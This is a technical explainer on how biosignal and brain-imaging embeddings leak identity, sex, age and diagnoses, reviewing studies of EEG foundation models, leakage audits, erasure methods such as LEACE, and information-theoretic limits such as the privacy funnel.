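# Removing sensitive information from biosignal representations while keeping what a task needs

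## What do biosignals reveal besides what a task needs?

A biosignal is a recording of the body's activity, such as the pulse or the electrical activity of the brain or heart. Applications use biosignals to detect an irregular heartbeat, score sleep, estimate mental workload or let a paralysed person move a cursor. Each application needs only a small part of the information in the recording, which can also reveal the person's identity, age, diseases and mood. The methods described here try to convert the signal into a form that keeps what the application needs and removes this other information before anyone else receives it.

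### Signals, encoders and representations

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages at the scalp produced by the combined activity of large numbers of nerve cells. Researchers usually summarise an EEG by its power in frequency bands, from delta (below 4 cycles per second) through theta, alpha and beta to gamma (above 30). Power in these bands changes with what a person is doing. For example, alpha power at the back of the head rises when the eyes close. Electrocardiography (ECG) measures the electrical activity of the heart. Photoplethysmography (PPG) tracks the pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back.

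A smartwatch can record both heart signals, ECG and PPG. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the Apple Watch. The wearer starts an ECG by touching the watch's crown with a finger of the other hand, which closes a circuit across the body for 30 seconds. The watch records PPG without any action by the wearer, for 60 seconds at a time, several times a day, while the wearer is fairly still.

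Few applications work directly on the raw measurements. An encoder is a trained neural network that turns a stretch of signal into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. The encoder of Abbaspourazad and colleagues takes a minute of PPG, which is 15,360 measurements (four optical channels, 64 times a second), and returns 256 numbers. A small classifier then computes an answer from them. The same 256 numbers can be used to answer many questions, which is convenient but also a privacy problem. Simpler systems compute a few chosen features, such as band powers, without a neural network. For privacy purposes, such a feature list is also a representation.

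Compression alone does not remove personal information, even when the encoder is trained for one narrow purpose. In *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a simple linear classifier could identify which of 15 people an EEG recording came from 48% of the time, compared with under 7% by guessing, using representations from an encoder trained to recognise emotions. The test recordings came from different sessions than the training recordings.

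### A headset that detects mental arithmetic

Suppose a headset reduces each short window of EEG to a few features and sends them to a service, which replies whether the wearer is resting or doing mental arithmetic. *NeuroPriv* (Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy, 2026) examined this case using the public dataset from *EEG During Mental Arithmetic Tasks* (Zyma, Seleznov and colleagues, 2018). The dataset covers 36 people, each recorded with a 23-channel laboratory system once at rest and once while repeatedly subtracting a two-digit number from a four-digit one. Gomasta and colleagues described each window with 17 numbers: the absolute and relative power in five frequency bands, four ratios between bands and three comparisons between regions of the head. They then trained standard classifiers on these numbers to answer the intended question and three unintended ones.

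| What the classifier predicts | Classes | Chance level | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or arithmetic | 2 | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| Sex | 2 | 0.500 | 0.858 |
| Age group | 3 | 0.333 | 0.789 |
| Which of the 36 people | 36 | 0.028 | 0.692 |

The features gave away the wearer's sex more reliably than the thing the service was for.

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. If there are *C* classes and the classifier gets a fraction *r*<sub>c</sub> of class *c* right, then

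BA = (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>C</sub>) / *C*.

The averaging matters when classes differ in size. The arithmetic dataset has 27 women and 9 men, according to *Functional network activation during a subtraction task*, which uses the same recordings. A classifier that ignored the signal and always predicted "woman" would be right for 75% of the people, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. For *C* classes, the chance level, which is the score of a classifier with no information, is 1/*C* however uneven the classes are.

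Leakage scores mean little without the chance level for comparison. A random guess among 36 people is right with probability 1/36, or 0.028, so the identity score of 0.692 is about 25 times chance. The score for sex is higher, but it is less than twice its own chance level.

In closed-set identification, an attacker has labelled recordings of everyone on a list, knows that the wearer is among them, and picks out which person it is. Biometric systems also perform verification, which *The Effect of Stress on a Personal Identification System* defines as checking whether someone is who they claim to be. Verification compares one recording with one other, so an attacker who can do it needs no list. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) trained a classifier to judge whether two averaged sets of EEG features came from the same person,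 and tested it on people who were not in its training data. In a dataset of 395 people, it ranked a same-person pair above a different-person pair 99.9% of the time. For 380 of them, though, both sets in the same-person pair came from a single sitting, so the result is only weak evidence that a person's recordings from different days can be linked.

### Identity, traits and states

What counts as sensitive depends on the task. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses "task necessity" to decide which information is sensitive. Under this criterion, identity is sensitive in a system that recognises emotions, but a system that logs people in by their brain signals needs their identity and not their emotions.

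Hanisch, Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data*, separate two harms. In identity disclosure, the attacker links a recording to a person, or links one person's accounts on different services. In attribute disclosure, the attacker learns something about a person, whether or not they know the person's name. Attributes can be traits, which stay the same in one person over the period that matters (sex, age, a chronic disease), or states, which change (mood, drowsiness, stress). Health information can be either. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, count a past diagnosis of hypertension or a history of smoking as static, and pregnancy or last night's sleep quality as transient. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WavesFM*, predicted traits such as obesity and the use of particular blood-pressure drugs from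 ordinary wrist recordings, using a model of pulse and motion data.

Unlike a state, a trait never varies within a person, so a classifier can score well on a trait just by recognising people from its training data. Ugail and colleagues demonstrated this with resting EEG from 33 patients with major depression and 30 healthy people. They cut the recordings into two-second segments and first split these at random, so the training and test data included segments from the same people. A simple classifier then separated patients from controls with an AUC of 0.9996. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient's segment above a random control's, and 0.5 is chance. When they kept each person's segments entirely in training or entirely in test, the AUC fell to 0.939. They also trained a classifier only to recognise the 63 individuals, without access to diagnoses, and it reached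 an AUC of 1.000 when they afterwards replaced each name with that person's diagnosis.

In a subject-disjoint split, nobody appears in both the training and the test data. This is the right design for testing whether a signal reveals a stranger's sex, age or disease. Closed-set identification cannot use it, because the attacker must already have recordings of the person. Figures for attribute leakage and identity leakage therefore measure different things, even when they appear in the same table.

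In the headset case, the finding about identity is more reliable than the finding about age. Gomasta and colleagues ran other experiments on a second partition of the same data, where the original features predicted age group at 0.322, slightly below chance, compared with 0.789 in the first partition. The identity score barely changed (0.718 compared with 0.692). The researchers do not explain how the partitions differ, but the higher age score may have come partly from recognising individuals. The age groups were also close together, since all the participants were students aged 17 to 26.

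### Why a person's EEG is recognisable

Each of the 36 people had only one recording session, so a classifier might have told them apart partly by how the cap was positioned that day or how well the electrodes made contact. Researchers have to record the same people in several sessions to separate differences between people from differences between sessions.

Yang, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Person-identifying brainprints are stably embedded in EEG mindprints*, recorded EEG from ten pairs of identical twins in four sessions a week apart. Each session had ten conditions, which included resting with eyes closed, resting with eyes open, and moving or imagining moving the hands or feet. Participants also had five free minutes to read or play games on their phones. The researchers removed eye-movement artefacts, cut the signals into two-second windows and computed the power between 4 and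 29 cycles per second at 30 electrodes. They trained a linear classifier on weeks 1 to 3 to identify the person and tested it on week 4, combining the predictions from 15 neighbouring windows by vote.

With eyes closed at rest, the classifier identified the right person 98.98% of the time among ten unrelated people, where chance is 10%. Its accuracy was 94.87% among five pairs of twins and 93.33% among all 20 participants. Without voting, accuracy on single windows was lower, at 91.57% for the unrelated group and 84.81% for the twins. An hour of headset recording contains far more than 15 windows, so leakage measured on single windows, like the 0.692 above, understates what an attacker could do with a whole recording.

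The signature also carried over between activities. Classifiers trained on one condition recognised people in the others, and even in the free period, well above chance. Recognition worked best at rest, so Yang and colleagues infer that mental activity masks the signature rather than producing it. They attribute the signature to brain structure and call it a brainprint, comparing it to how a person's vocal cords shape their voice whatever they say.

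The study had to rule out sources other than brain activity. Heart activity lies below the frequencies it used. Muscle activity lies mostly above 20 cycles per second, and people could still be identified accurately without that range. Eye movements did not fully account for the result either. Head shape was harder to rule out because it affects how the electrodes' signals relate to one another, so the study also trained a classifier that used only one electrode at a time. This classifier still identified people with 26% accuracy, against a chance level of 5% for 20 people, so head shape does not explain the whole result but may contribute to it. The source hardly matters for privacy, because an attacker can use the effects of head shape as well as brain activity to identify someone.

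Ugail and colleagues analysed 630 band-power features from 15 people in four sessions spread over 199 days. Differences between people accounted for 70.2% of the variation in these features, and differences between sessions for 2.4%. The remaining 27.4% covered everything that changed within a session, including any change of mental state. A classifier trained on the first day recognised people on the last day with a balanced accuracy of 0.750, against a chance level of 0.067. The researchers did not discard noisy segments, so some of this stability may come from the recording set-up.

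Other groups have found much weaker recognition across days. *Balancing noise reduction and neural signature preservation in EEG biometrics* reports 97% accuracy within a session but an average of 34% across sessions (52% for rest with eyes closed). In *Interpretable Spectral Features for Cross-Session EEG Biometric Identification and Verification*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained on one day and tested on another with 14 people. Their best method was right 47% of the time (chance is 7%). But when they added labelled examples from 5% of the second day's trials, four standard classifiers rose to between 95% and 99.9%.

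These results are compatible because Yang and colleagues trained on recordings from three separate weeks, which lets a classifier ignore the peculiarities of any one day. When they trained on a single day, accuracy also fell as the gap to the test day grew. A stable signature exists, but an attacker needs either recordings from several days or a few labelled recordings from the new day to exploit it fully.

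There is less evidence on consumer headsets with few electrodes. Chen and colleagues identified the person in 83% of trials using only the four most informative of their 64 electrodes, when they had labelled data from the second day. With a five-channel consumer headset, Ugail and colleagues could identify people within a dataset but failed completely when the mental task changed between training and test. They treat that failure as provisional because errors in the released file had merged some participants' identity numbers.

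### What is released, and what the attacker holds

A threat model is a description of what leaves the device, who receives it and what the recipient already knows. The headset could send the raw EEG, which exposes everything in it. It could instead send a cleaned EEG, which existing software can still use but which has been altered to hide the wearer's identity, or it could send a representation. It could also do all the computing itself and send only the answer, "rest" or "arithmetic". A single answer reveals very little else, although Sun and colleagues point out that stored outputs can build up into a long-term profile. Sending only the answer also requires the device to run the whole model, and the service cannot later use old data to answer a new question. Most of the research on removal concerns the representation or the cleaned signal, which keep more useful information than the answer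 alone but can also leak more.

Hanisch and colleagues assume that the attacker is the service provider, which receives the data legitimately, is free to analyse it in any way and may hold earlier recordings of the same user. Gomasta and colleagues assume an attacker who has labelled recordings from the same population, but not the raw EEG or the encoder's internal parameters.

Encryption in transit and in storage keeps out third parties, but it does not protect against this attacker, because the service decrypts the representation to use it and can then train any classifier it wants. Stronger cryptographic methods compute on data while it remains encrypted, which can hide the input from the service altogether but requires more computation. Even these methods cannot make a representation safe once someone is meant to have it unencrypted.

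Federated learning applies to the training stage. Hospitals or devices train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates, while the recordings stay where they are. This partly protects the training data, although Sun and colleagues note that the updates can themselves reveal something about the recordings. It does not protect the features a finished product sends out each time someone wears it. Splitting a network so that its first layers run on the device and the rest on a server has a similar weakness. Gomasta and colleagues cite earlier work in which the intermediate values remained highly correlated with the raw signal. They argue that even a low correlation would not show that the sensitive attribute is hidden, because a classifier may still find it in values that look nothing like the original.

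They therefore measure leakage with an attack, training new classifiers on whatever the device releases and comparing the best score with chance. Their protective encoder lowers the identification score in the headset case from 0.692 to 0.206, which is still about seven times chance.

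## How much sensitive information do pretrained models keep?

Gomasta and colleagues chose their 17 headset features by hand. Many newer systems instead use a foundation model, a large encoder that one laboratory trains on thousands of hours of recordings and others reuse. Users often freeze the encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. A hospital or headset company could then store or share the embeddings in place of the EEG. These encoders are trained without identity labels, but people are often easier to identify from the embeddings than from the raw signal.

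### Learning to fill in gaps

Most EEG foundation models learn by predicting hidden parts of a recording from the visible parts. The training program cuts the recording into short patches, hides some of them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the hidden ones well. This pretraining needs no labels because the correct answers come from the recording.

*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) compares LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. LaBraM predicts a code for each hidden patch of the recording, and a second network uses the code to rebuild the patch's frequency content. CBraMod and REVE reconstruct the signal itself. REVE learned from about 60,000 hours of EEG from 25,000 people. A fourth model, NeuroGPT, predicts each piece of a recording from the pieces before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers used 5,656 hours of hospital recordings,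 according to *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025).

This exercise favours whatever the visible and hidden patches have in common. A person's habitual brain rhythms are present in both, while a passing mental event may be in only one. Lin and colleagues point to one stable ingredient in particular, the aperiodic background. Power in an EEG falls steadily as frequency rises, and rhythms such as alpha stand out as peaks above that slope. The power *P* at frequency *f* is roughly

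log<sub>10</sub> *P*(*f*) = *b* − χ log<sub>10</sub> *f* + peaks,

where *b* sets the height of the background and χ its steepness. Both numbers differ between people and persist from one session to the next. The background also contains most of the low-frequency power, so a network that minimises squared error gains a lot by getting it right.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the background carries identity by removing it from the EEG before encoding. This lowered a classifier's accuracy at identifying people by 9 to 19 percentage points for LaBraM and CBraMod on all four datasets. Removing the peaks instead changed accuracy by less than one point. REVE's embeddings identified people about as well without the background as with it, so their identity information must come from something else. The experiment does not establish why pretraining keeps identity information, and Lin and colleagues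 offer the squared-error explanation as a hypothesis.

### Before and after pretraining

*Self-supervised EEG pretraining amplifies individual differences in neural representations* makes the most direct comparison, testing NeuroGPT's embeddings against raw EEG and against embeddings from networks with random parameters. It used EEG from 18 people, recorded at the same time as functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain. The pretrained embeddings brought out individual differences more strongly than the raw EEG or the random networks' embeddings, and they also predicted the fMRI signal better. The random networks are an important control because they separate the effect of pretraining from that of the network's design.

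An encoder cannot create information about a person that the EEG lacked, but it can make the existing information easier to extract with a simple classifier. For example, *DEFT* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear classifier recovered identity more easily from frozen CBraMod embeddings than from raw EEG, while its accuracy on the intended tasks improved only modestly. Lin and colleagues found that identity became readable within the first two or three processing blocks of the encoders they examined.

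Embeddings also reveal personal attributes. The encoder in *STST-JEPA* (2026) was pretrained without sex labels, but a classifier trained on its embeddings predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.891 on held-out data. Predictions of whether a person's eyes were open or closed were slightly less accurate, at 0.863. As with identity, longer recordings reveal more. According to *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026), the embedding of one short stretch carries far less information about age, sex or body mass index than a whole night does.

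### When identity passes for a clinical marker

Lin and colleagues were mainly concerned with medical research, where identity information can make a model's performance look better than it is. They tested LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE on four small datasets covering mental arithmetic (the same 36 people as in the headset case), sleep deprivation, Alzheimer's disease and chronic stress. The encoders turned five-second windows of EEG into embeddings.

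An earlier evaluation on the stress dataset reported a balanced accuracy of 0.905, with recordings from the same people in the training and test data. When the training and test data came from different people, the three models scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Fourteen of the 17 people had the same stress label in all their recordings, so a model could score well in the earlier test by recognising people, as with Ugail and colleagues' depression data.

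A subject-disjoint split removes that shortcut but leaves another. If the patients in a study are older than the controls, a classifier can separate new patients from new controls by stable, age-related features of their EEG, without detecting the disease. Lin and colleagues call this ambiguity the Identity Trap. A good score may come from a real marker of the disease, from personal traits that correlate with it in that group, or from a mixture.

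To see how much room there is for such traits, they measured what share of the variation in the embeddings comes from differences between people:

share = Σ<sub>s</sub> *n*<sub>s</sub> ‖m<sub>s</sub> − m‖² / Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖x<sub>i</sub> − m‖².

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of window *i*, *n*<sub>s</sub> is the number of windows from person *s*, m<sub>s</sub> is that person's average embedding, and m is the average over everyone. The share ranged from 18% to 59%, depending on the model and dataset. The same calculation for the task label or diagnosis gave 0.5% to 6.6%.

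Even in random numbers, identity would have a larger share than the label, because there are more people than labels. In the arithmetic data, with 36 people and 1,707 windows, identity's share would be about 35/1,706, or 2%, by chance. Its share in LaBraM's representations was 27%, 13 times as much, and the excess was larger on the other datasets. Fine-tuning, which also adapts the encoder's own parameters to the new task, raised identity's share in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The label's share grew clearly only for arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease, where earlier research had already established an EEG marker.

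The recording site can mislead in the same way. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), classifiers using embeddings from five EEG encoders told two clinical datasets apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) used fMRI embeddings from BrainLM in a nine-site study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A linear classifier identified the scanning site correctly for 94% of people, while its accuracy on the diagnosis was 67%. With a second model, diagnostic accuracy reached 100% when all the patients came from one site and all the controls from another, where site alone separated the groups. The site may itself be sensitive, since it can reveal which hospital treated someone.

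### Removing identity with a linear map

Lin and colleagues next tried to delete identity from the frozen embeddings with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method that needs no further training of the encoder. It changes each embedding as little as possible while making every person's average embedding the same:

x′ = x − W<sup>−1</sup>PW(x − m).

The matrix W first rescales the embedding so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then projects onto the directions in which people's averages differ, and the formula subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along them. For *k* people there are at most *k* − 1 such directions, so erasing the identities of 36 people removes 35 of LaBraM's 200 dimensions. Once the averages are equal, no linear classifier can beat chance at telling these people apart. A nonlinear classifier still might, because two people with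 the same average can differ in the spread or shape of their data.

| Dataset | Chance | Identity before, linear classifier | Identity after, nonlinear classifier (LaBraM / CBraMod / REVE) | Change in task accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 2.8% | 71–99% | 1.6 / 2.5 / 3.3% | +6 to +12 |
| Sleep deprivation | 2.8% | 73–97% | 4.3 / 5.5 / 56.4% | +1 to +7 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5% | 91–99% | 1.5 / 1.4 / 11.5% | undefined |
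| Chronic stress | 6–7% | 59–98% | 6.9 / 5.2 / 40.0% | undefined |

The accuracy of linear classifiers fell to chance or below on every dataset, as the mathematics guarantees. The nonlinear classifier did little better on LaBraM and CBraMod, but it still identified 56% of REVE's windows in the sleep-deprivation data, about 20 times chance. Tao and colleagues found the same problem when they used a standard statistical correction to remove scanning site from BrainLM's embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the site dropped from 94% to 29%, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 64%. Testing removal only with the kind of classifier it was designed to defeat therefore overstates how much information was removed.

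Accuracy on the arithmetic task rose after erasure, to 0.875 for LaBraM. It also rose by 4 to 27 points on three other datasets with well-established EEG markers, including imagined movement, but changed by −18 to +5 points on two datasets without such markers. Identity can therefore act as noise that hides the task, and in those cases it can be removed without lowering accuracy.

The gains are probably larger than a working product would achieve. The method used the identity labels of everyone in the dataset, including people in the test set. Giving everyone the same average places each test person's resting and arithmetic recordings on opposite sides of a common centre, which helps the classifier. A device would first have to collect enough data from a new user to estimate their average. For Alzheimer's disease and stress, Lin and colleagues report no change in accuracy because a label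 that never varies within a person lies among the directions that the method erases.

### An audit of released embeddings

*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) audits the same kind of model from the attacker's side. It covers BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT (another model that learned from masked EEG), and assumes that a service releases their embeddings but withholds the EEG. It considers four things the embeddings could leak: the waveform, membership in the training data, identity, and "spectral attributes".

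These attributes are features of the EEG's power spectrum, not diagnoses, sex or age. An encoder that discarded the spectrum would be useless for many tasks, so some leakage is unavoidable. This leakage matters for privacy because the spectrum can itself identify people, as the band powers did in the headset case.

The main experiment used 20 people from a public dataset on real and imagined movement. Tai trained decoders to reconstruct the spectral features from the embeddings of 13 people and tested them on the other seven, repeating this for five random splits. The score is a gain in correlation:

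gain = corr(true features, decoded features) − the best correlation from a control.

One control replaced the embeddings with random numbers, and another shuffled them so that each was paired with the wrong window. Both controls gave results near zero, which rules out the possibility that the decoder scored well just by predicting typical spectra. The gains for new people were 0.399 for BIOT, 0.284 for LaBraM and 0.387 for EEGPT. Gains stayed positive when Tai repeated the test with LaBraM on three other datasets, which covered sleep, a laboratory experiment and children's clinical EEG.

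Tai then asked whether a decoder built for one encoder also works on another. The attacker passes each window of the training recordings through both encoders. They fit a linear decoder that predicts the spectral features from the first encoder's embeddings, and a linear "bridge" that converts the second encoder's embeddings into the first's. They then pass a new person's embedding from the second encoder through the bridge and into the decoder.

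| Embeddings under attack | Gain with a decoder trained on them | Gain with a decoder carried over from another encoder |
|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 0.399 | 0.426 (LaBraM), 0.435 (EEGPT) |
| LaBraM | 0.284 | 0.292 (BIOT), 0.244 (EEGPT) |
| EEGPT | 0.387 | 0.366 (BIOT), 0.368 (LaBraM) |

The transfer worked in all six directions. The gain was weakest from EEGPT to LaBraM, but even there the 95% confidence interval began above zero, at 0.081. Tai treats these intervals as a check on stability because each comes from five overlapping splits of the same 20 people.

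The carried-over decoders did about as well as the ones trained directly, although the direct decoders were neural networks and the carried-over ones were linear. The three encoders evidently store much of the same spectral information in a form that a linear map can recover, so switching encoders does not protect it. The transfer gives an attacker little extra power, though, because anyone who can run recordings through the second encoder could train a decoder directly on its output.

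Tai also proves a condition under which transfer must succeed. If β measures how far the spectral information in the two encoders overlaps, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the gain is at least

√(β / (1 + τ²)) − ε − ρ,

where τ² is the noise in the second encoder's embeddings, ε is the loss from an imperfect bridge and ρ is the highest score of a control. Tai did not measure β. Ignoring noise and bridge error, the observed gains correspond to values between 0.008 and 0.198, which are consistent with the theorem but do not test it.

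#### Identity, membership and the waveform

Identification worked well on some of the same embeddings when the attacker had labelled examples of all 20 people. Assigning each new window to the person whose average embedding was nearest was correct 95% of the time for BIOT, 76% for LaBraM and 47% for EEGPT, against a chance level of 5%. The examples and test windows came from the same recording run, so, as in the headset case, the scores may partly reflect the session rather than the person. On the sleep data, accuracy was only 20% among 13 people (chance is 8%). The audit does not show that an attacker can identify someone missing from the reference set, and Tai explicitly excludes that claim.

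In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. Tai's attack reached AUCs between 0.50 and 0.70, depending on the dataset and encoder, and 0.70 is well above chance. Tai describes this leak as weak compared with the spectral one, but the first is measured by AUC and the second by correlation, so they can't be compared directly. The attack targeted the small classifier on top of the frozen encoder, so it did not test whether an attacker can tell if someone's EEG was used for pretraining. The audit did not show that an attacker can reconstruct the waveform.

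#### Defences that failed

Adding random noise to the embeddings reduced identification much more than it reduced spectral leakage. At the highest noise level, identification accuracy fell to 26% for BIOT and 17% for each of the other two models, while the spectral gains were still 0.345, 0.313 and 0.215. Identification accuracy was still 77% after compressing the embeddings to 16 numbers, and 67% after randomly deleting some of their coordinates at the strongest setting.

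An attacker who knows the noise level can give less weight to the noisiest coordinates. On the sleep data, this raised balanced accuracy for sleep-wake classification from 0.799 to 0.817 under the strongest noise, compared with 0.907 without noise. Here the noise had mainly reduced accuracy on a task that a legitimate user might want to perform.

Tai also trained the small classifier with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the result. Moderate settings changed almost nothing, and the strictest setting destroyed both accuracy and leakage. The attribute treated as sensitive was the sleep stage, which was also what the task was to predict. Leakage therefore could not have fallen while the task still worked, so the result is not evidence against differential privacy. The noise and compression results are more informative, although none of these defences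 was designed to find and remove a particular attribute.

### Why one leakage score is not enough

The EEG audits rarely run strong tests of both linkage and a personal attribute on the same embeddings. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) did so for scans of brain anatomy. They used five frozen encoders and two datasets of repeat scans taken over weeks or years, OASIS-2 (150 people) and MIRIAD (69 people).

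To test linkage, they checked whether the closest embedding to each scan's, among all the other scans, came from the same person. For sex, they trained a classifier and tested it on people who were not in its training data.

| Encoder | Linkage, OASIS-2 | Linkage, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 99.4% | 0.677 | 0.695 |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 97.5% | 0.789 | 0.872 |
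| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 97.1% | 0.701 | 0.779 |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 97.3% | 0.909 | 0.955 |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 77.5% | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Chance | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Of the five encoders, AnatCL was the easiest to link but revealed sex the least reliably. SAM-Med3D was the hardest to link on both datasets, but its embeddings revealed sex more reliably than those of three other encoders. A hospital that chose an encoder by its linkage score alone could expose more about its patients' sex.

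Linkage was easier on MIRIAD partly because it has fewer people and more scans of each, which gives an attacker more chances of a close match. High linkage does not require training on brain scans. DINO-ViT was trained on ordinary photographs, and its embeddings still linked 82% of the OASIS-2 scans to the right person. SAM-Med3D is the only one of the five encoders trained on a specific supervised task, outlining organs in medical images, and Bajar and colleagues suggest that this may explain its low linkage. But the encoders also differ in design, training data and scan preparation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training objective.

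## When can sensitive information be removed without losing the task?

When Lin and colleagues erased identity from frozen EEG embeddings, classifiers became better at detecting mental arithmetic. For Alzheimer's disease, the same operation left nothing to measure, because each person's recordings all had the same diagnosis. The outcomes differ because the sensitive attribute is related differently to each task, and no choice of encoder can change that relation. Information theory gives exact limits on what removal can achieve for a given relation.

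### Measuring what a release reveals

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity *T* that takes the value *t* with probability *p*(*t*), it is

H(T) = −Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*(*t*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*t*).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 36 equally likely people has log<sub>2</sub> 36, or 5.17 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

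I(U;T) = H(T) − H(T|U),

where H(T|U) is the uncertainty about *T* that remains once *U* is known. Suppose a person imagines moving the left and right hand equally often, and a decoder names the correct side 80% of the time. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, the entropy of an 80/20 choice, so the decoder's output carries 0.278 bits about the movement. Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are independent. In that case no classifier can predict one from the other better than chance, however powerful it is.

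In the removal problem, a device records a signal *X* that carries information about a task label *T* and a sensitive attribute *S*. It computes a release *U* from *X*, possibly adding randomness, and sends only *U*. The aim is to keep the mutual information I(U;T) high and I(U;S) low. Since *U* depends on *T* and *S* only through *X*, it cannot contain more information about either than *X* does. Likewise, nothing the recipient computes from *U* alone can contain more information about *S* than *U* does.

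Even a small leak can matter. If *S* is a balanced yes-or-no attribute, a leak of 0.01 bits can let an attacker guess it correctly up to 56% of the time.

### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, posed the problem as an optimisation. Among all random rules for turning *X* into *U*, find the one that achieves

minimum I(S;U), subject to I(X;U) ≥ R.

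The number R sets the minimum information about the signal X that the release U must preserve. Constraining I(X;U) suits a user who wants to share data for many purposes. For a single task T, I(U;T) replaces I(X;U) in the constraint. The information bottleneck, an older method, instead makes I(X;U) small while preserving the information U carries about a chosen variable.

Makhdoumi and colleagues also showed why mutual information is a sensible measure of leakage. Suppose an attacker pays a cost for a bad guess about *S*, and the cost never exceeds L in size. Seeing *U* then lowers the attacker's average cost by at most

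2√2 · L · √I(S;U),

with the information measured in natural units (1 bit is 0.693 of them). A low I(S;U) therefore limits every attack of this kind at once, whatever the attacker is trying to achieve. The guarantee is loose, though. For a leak of 0.01 bits and an attacker who only cares about guessing correctly, it allows a gain of 24 percentage points, when the true maximum for a balanced yes-or-no attribute is 6.

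The funnel is a non-convex optimisation problem, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Makhdoumi and colleagues proposed a greedy algorithm that starts by releasing *X* unchanged. It then repeatedly merges the two output values whose merger reduces leakage the most, and stops when any further merger would break the constraint.

### Releases that reveal nothing about the attribute

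The strictest setting of the funnel is I(U;S) = 0. A device can always achieve this by sending a constant, so *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) reserves the term "perfect privacy" for cases where the release also carries some information about the signal.

A worked example in Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, shows how this is possible. The signal has four possible values, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The probability that the person has the sensitive attribute is 30%, 80%, 50% or 40%, depending on the value, and 46.25% overall. The best private release uses three symbols, each of which mixes two signal values. When the recipient sees the most common symbol, the signal had the first value with probability 0.675 and the second with probability 0.325. The probability of the attribute is then

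0.675 × 0.30 + 0.325 × 0.80 = 0.4625,

the same as before the recipient saw anything. The other two symbols balance in the same way. The release keeps 0.906 of the signal's 1.75 bits and leaks nothing about the attribute.

Such a mixture exists whenever the signal has more possible values than the attribute. It may still be useless for the task, because the part of the signal it keeps may be unrelated to *T*. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, therefore also require that there be a way to shift probability from some signal values to others that leaves the odds of *S* unchanged but changes the odds of *T*.

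The paper's numerical example has four equally likely signal values. The sensitive attribute *S* depends only on whether the value is in the first pair or the second. The probability of a positive task label *T* is 40%, 20%, 30% and 10% for the four values. Shifting from the first value to the second doesn't change the probability of *S* but halves the probability of a positive label, so a useful private release exists. The device can report only whether the value came first or second in its pair, which keeps 0.039 of the 0.050 bits the signal holds about the task. The paper's formula is stricter than its verbal condition because it requires a shift that is orthogonal to every shift leaving *T* unchanged. No shift in this example meets that requirement, yet a useful private release exists, so the formula cannot be a necessary condition.

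Hiding an attribute completely can also require a release that carries no information about the signal. Rassouli and Gündüz prove this for releases computed from a single-number signal that is correlated with the attribute and jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped) with it. If the recording has many coordinates and is still jointly Gaussian with the attribute, a release can keep some of the signal, because any linear combination of coordinates that is uncorrelated with the attribute is also independent of it. Real embeddings are not Gaussian, which is why Lin and colleagues could remove every linear trace of identity from REVE and still find that a nonlinear classifier recognised people.

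### A task unrelated to identity

In a typical motor-imagery experiment, every participant imagines left and right movements equally often. A participant's identity S gives no information about the imagined side T, so I(S;T) = 0. If the device can decode the side from the EEG without error, it can release only that side as U. Then I(U;T) = 1 bit, the maximum possible, and I(U;S) = 0, the minimum.

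Real decoders make mistakes that can identify people. Suppose a decoder outputs "left" 70% of the time for one user and 50% of the time for another, although both imagine each side equally often. A single output carries only 0.03 bits of information about which of the two is wearing the headset, but an attacker who sees 100 independent outputs from the same person can tell the two apart about 98% of the time by counting the "lefts".

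### A disease that never changes

Now suppose the task is to detect a chronic disease in four people, two of whom are ill. Each person's diagnosis is fixed, so anyone who knows the identity also knows the diagnosis. In this situation the information about identity splits exactly into two parts:

I(U;S) = I(U;T) + I(U;S|T).

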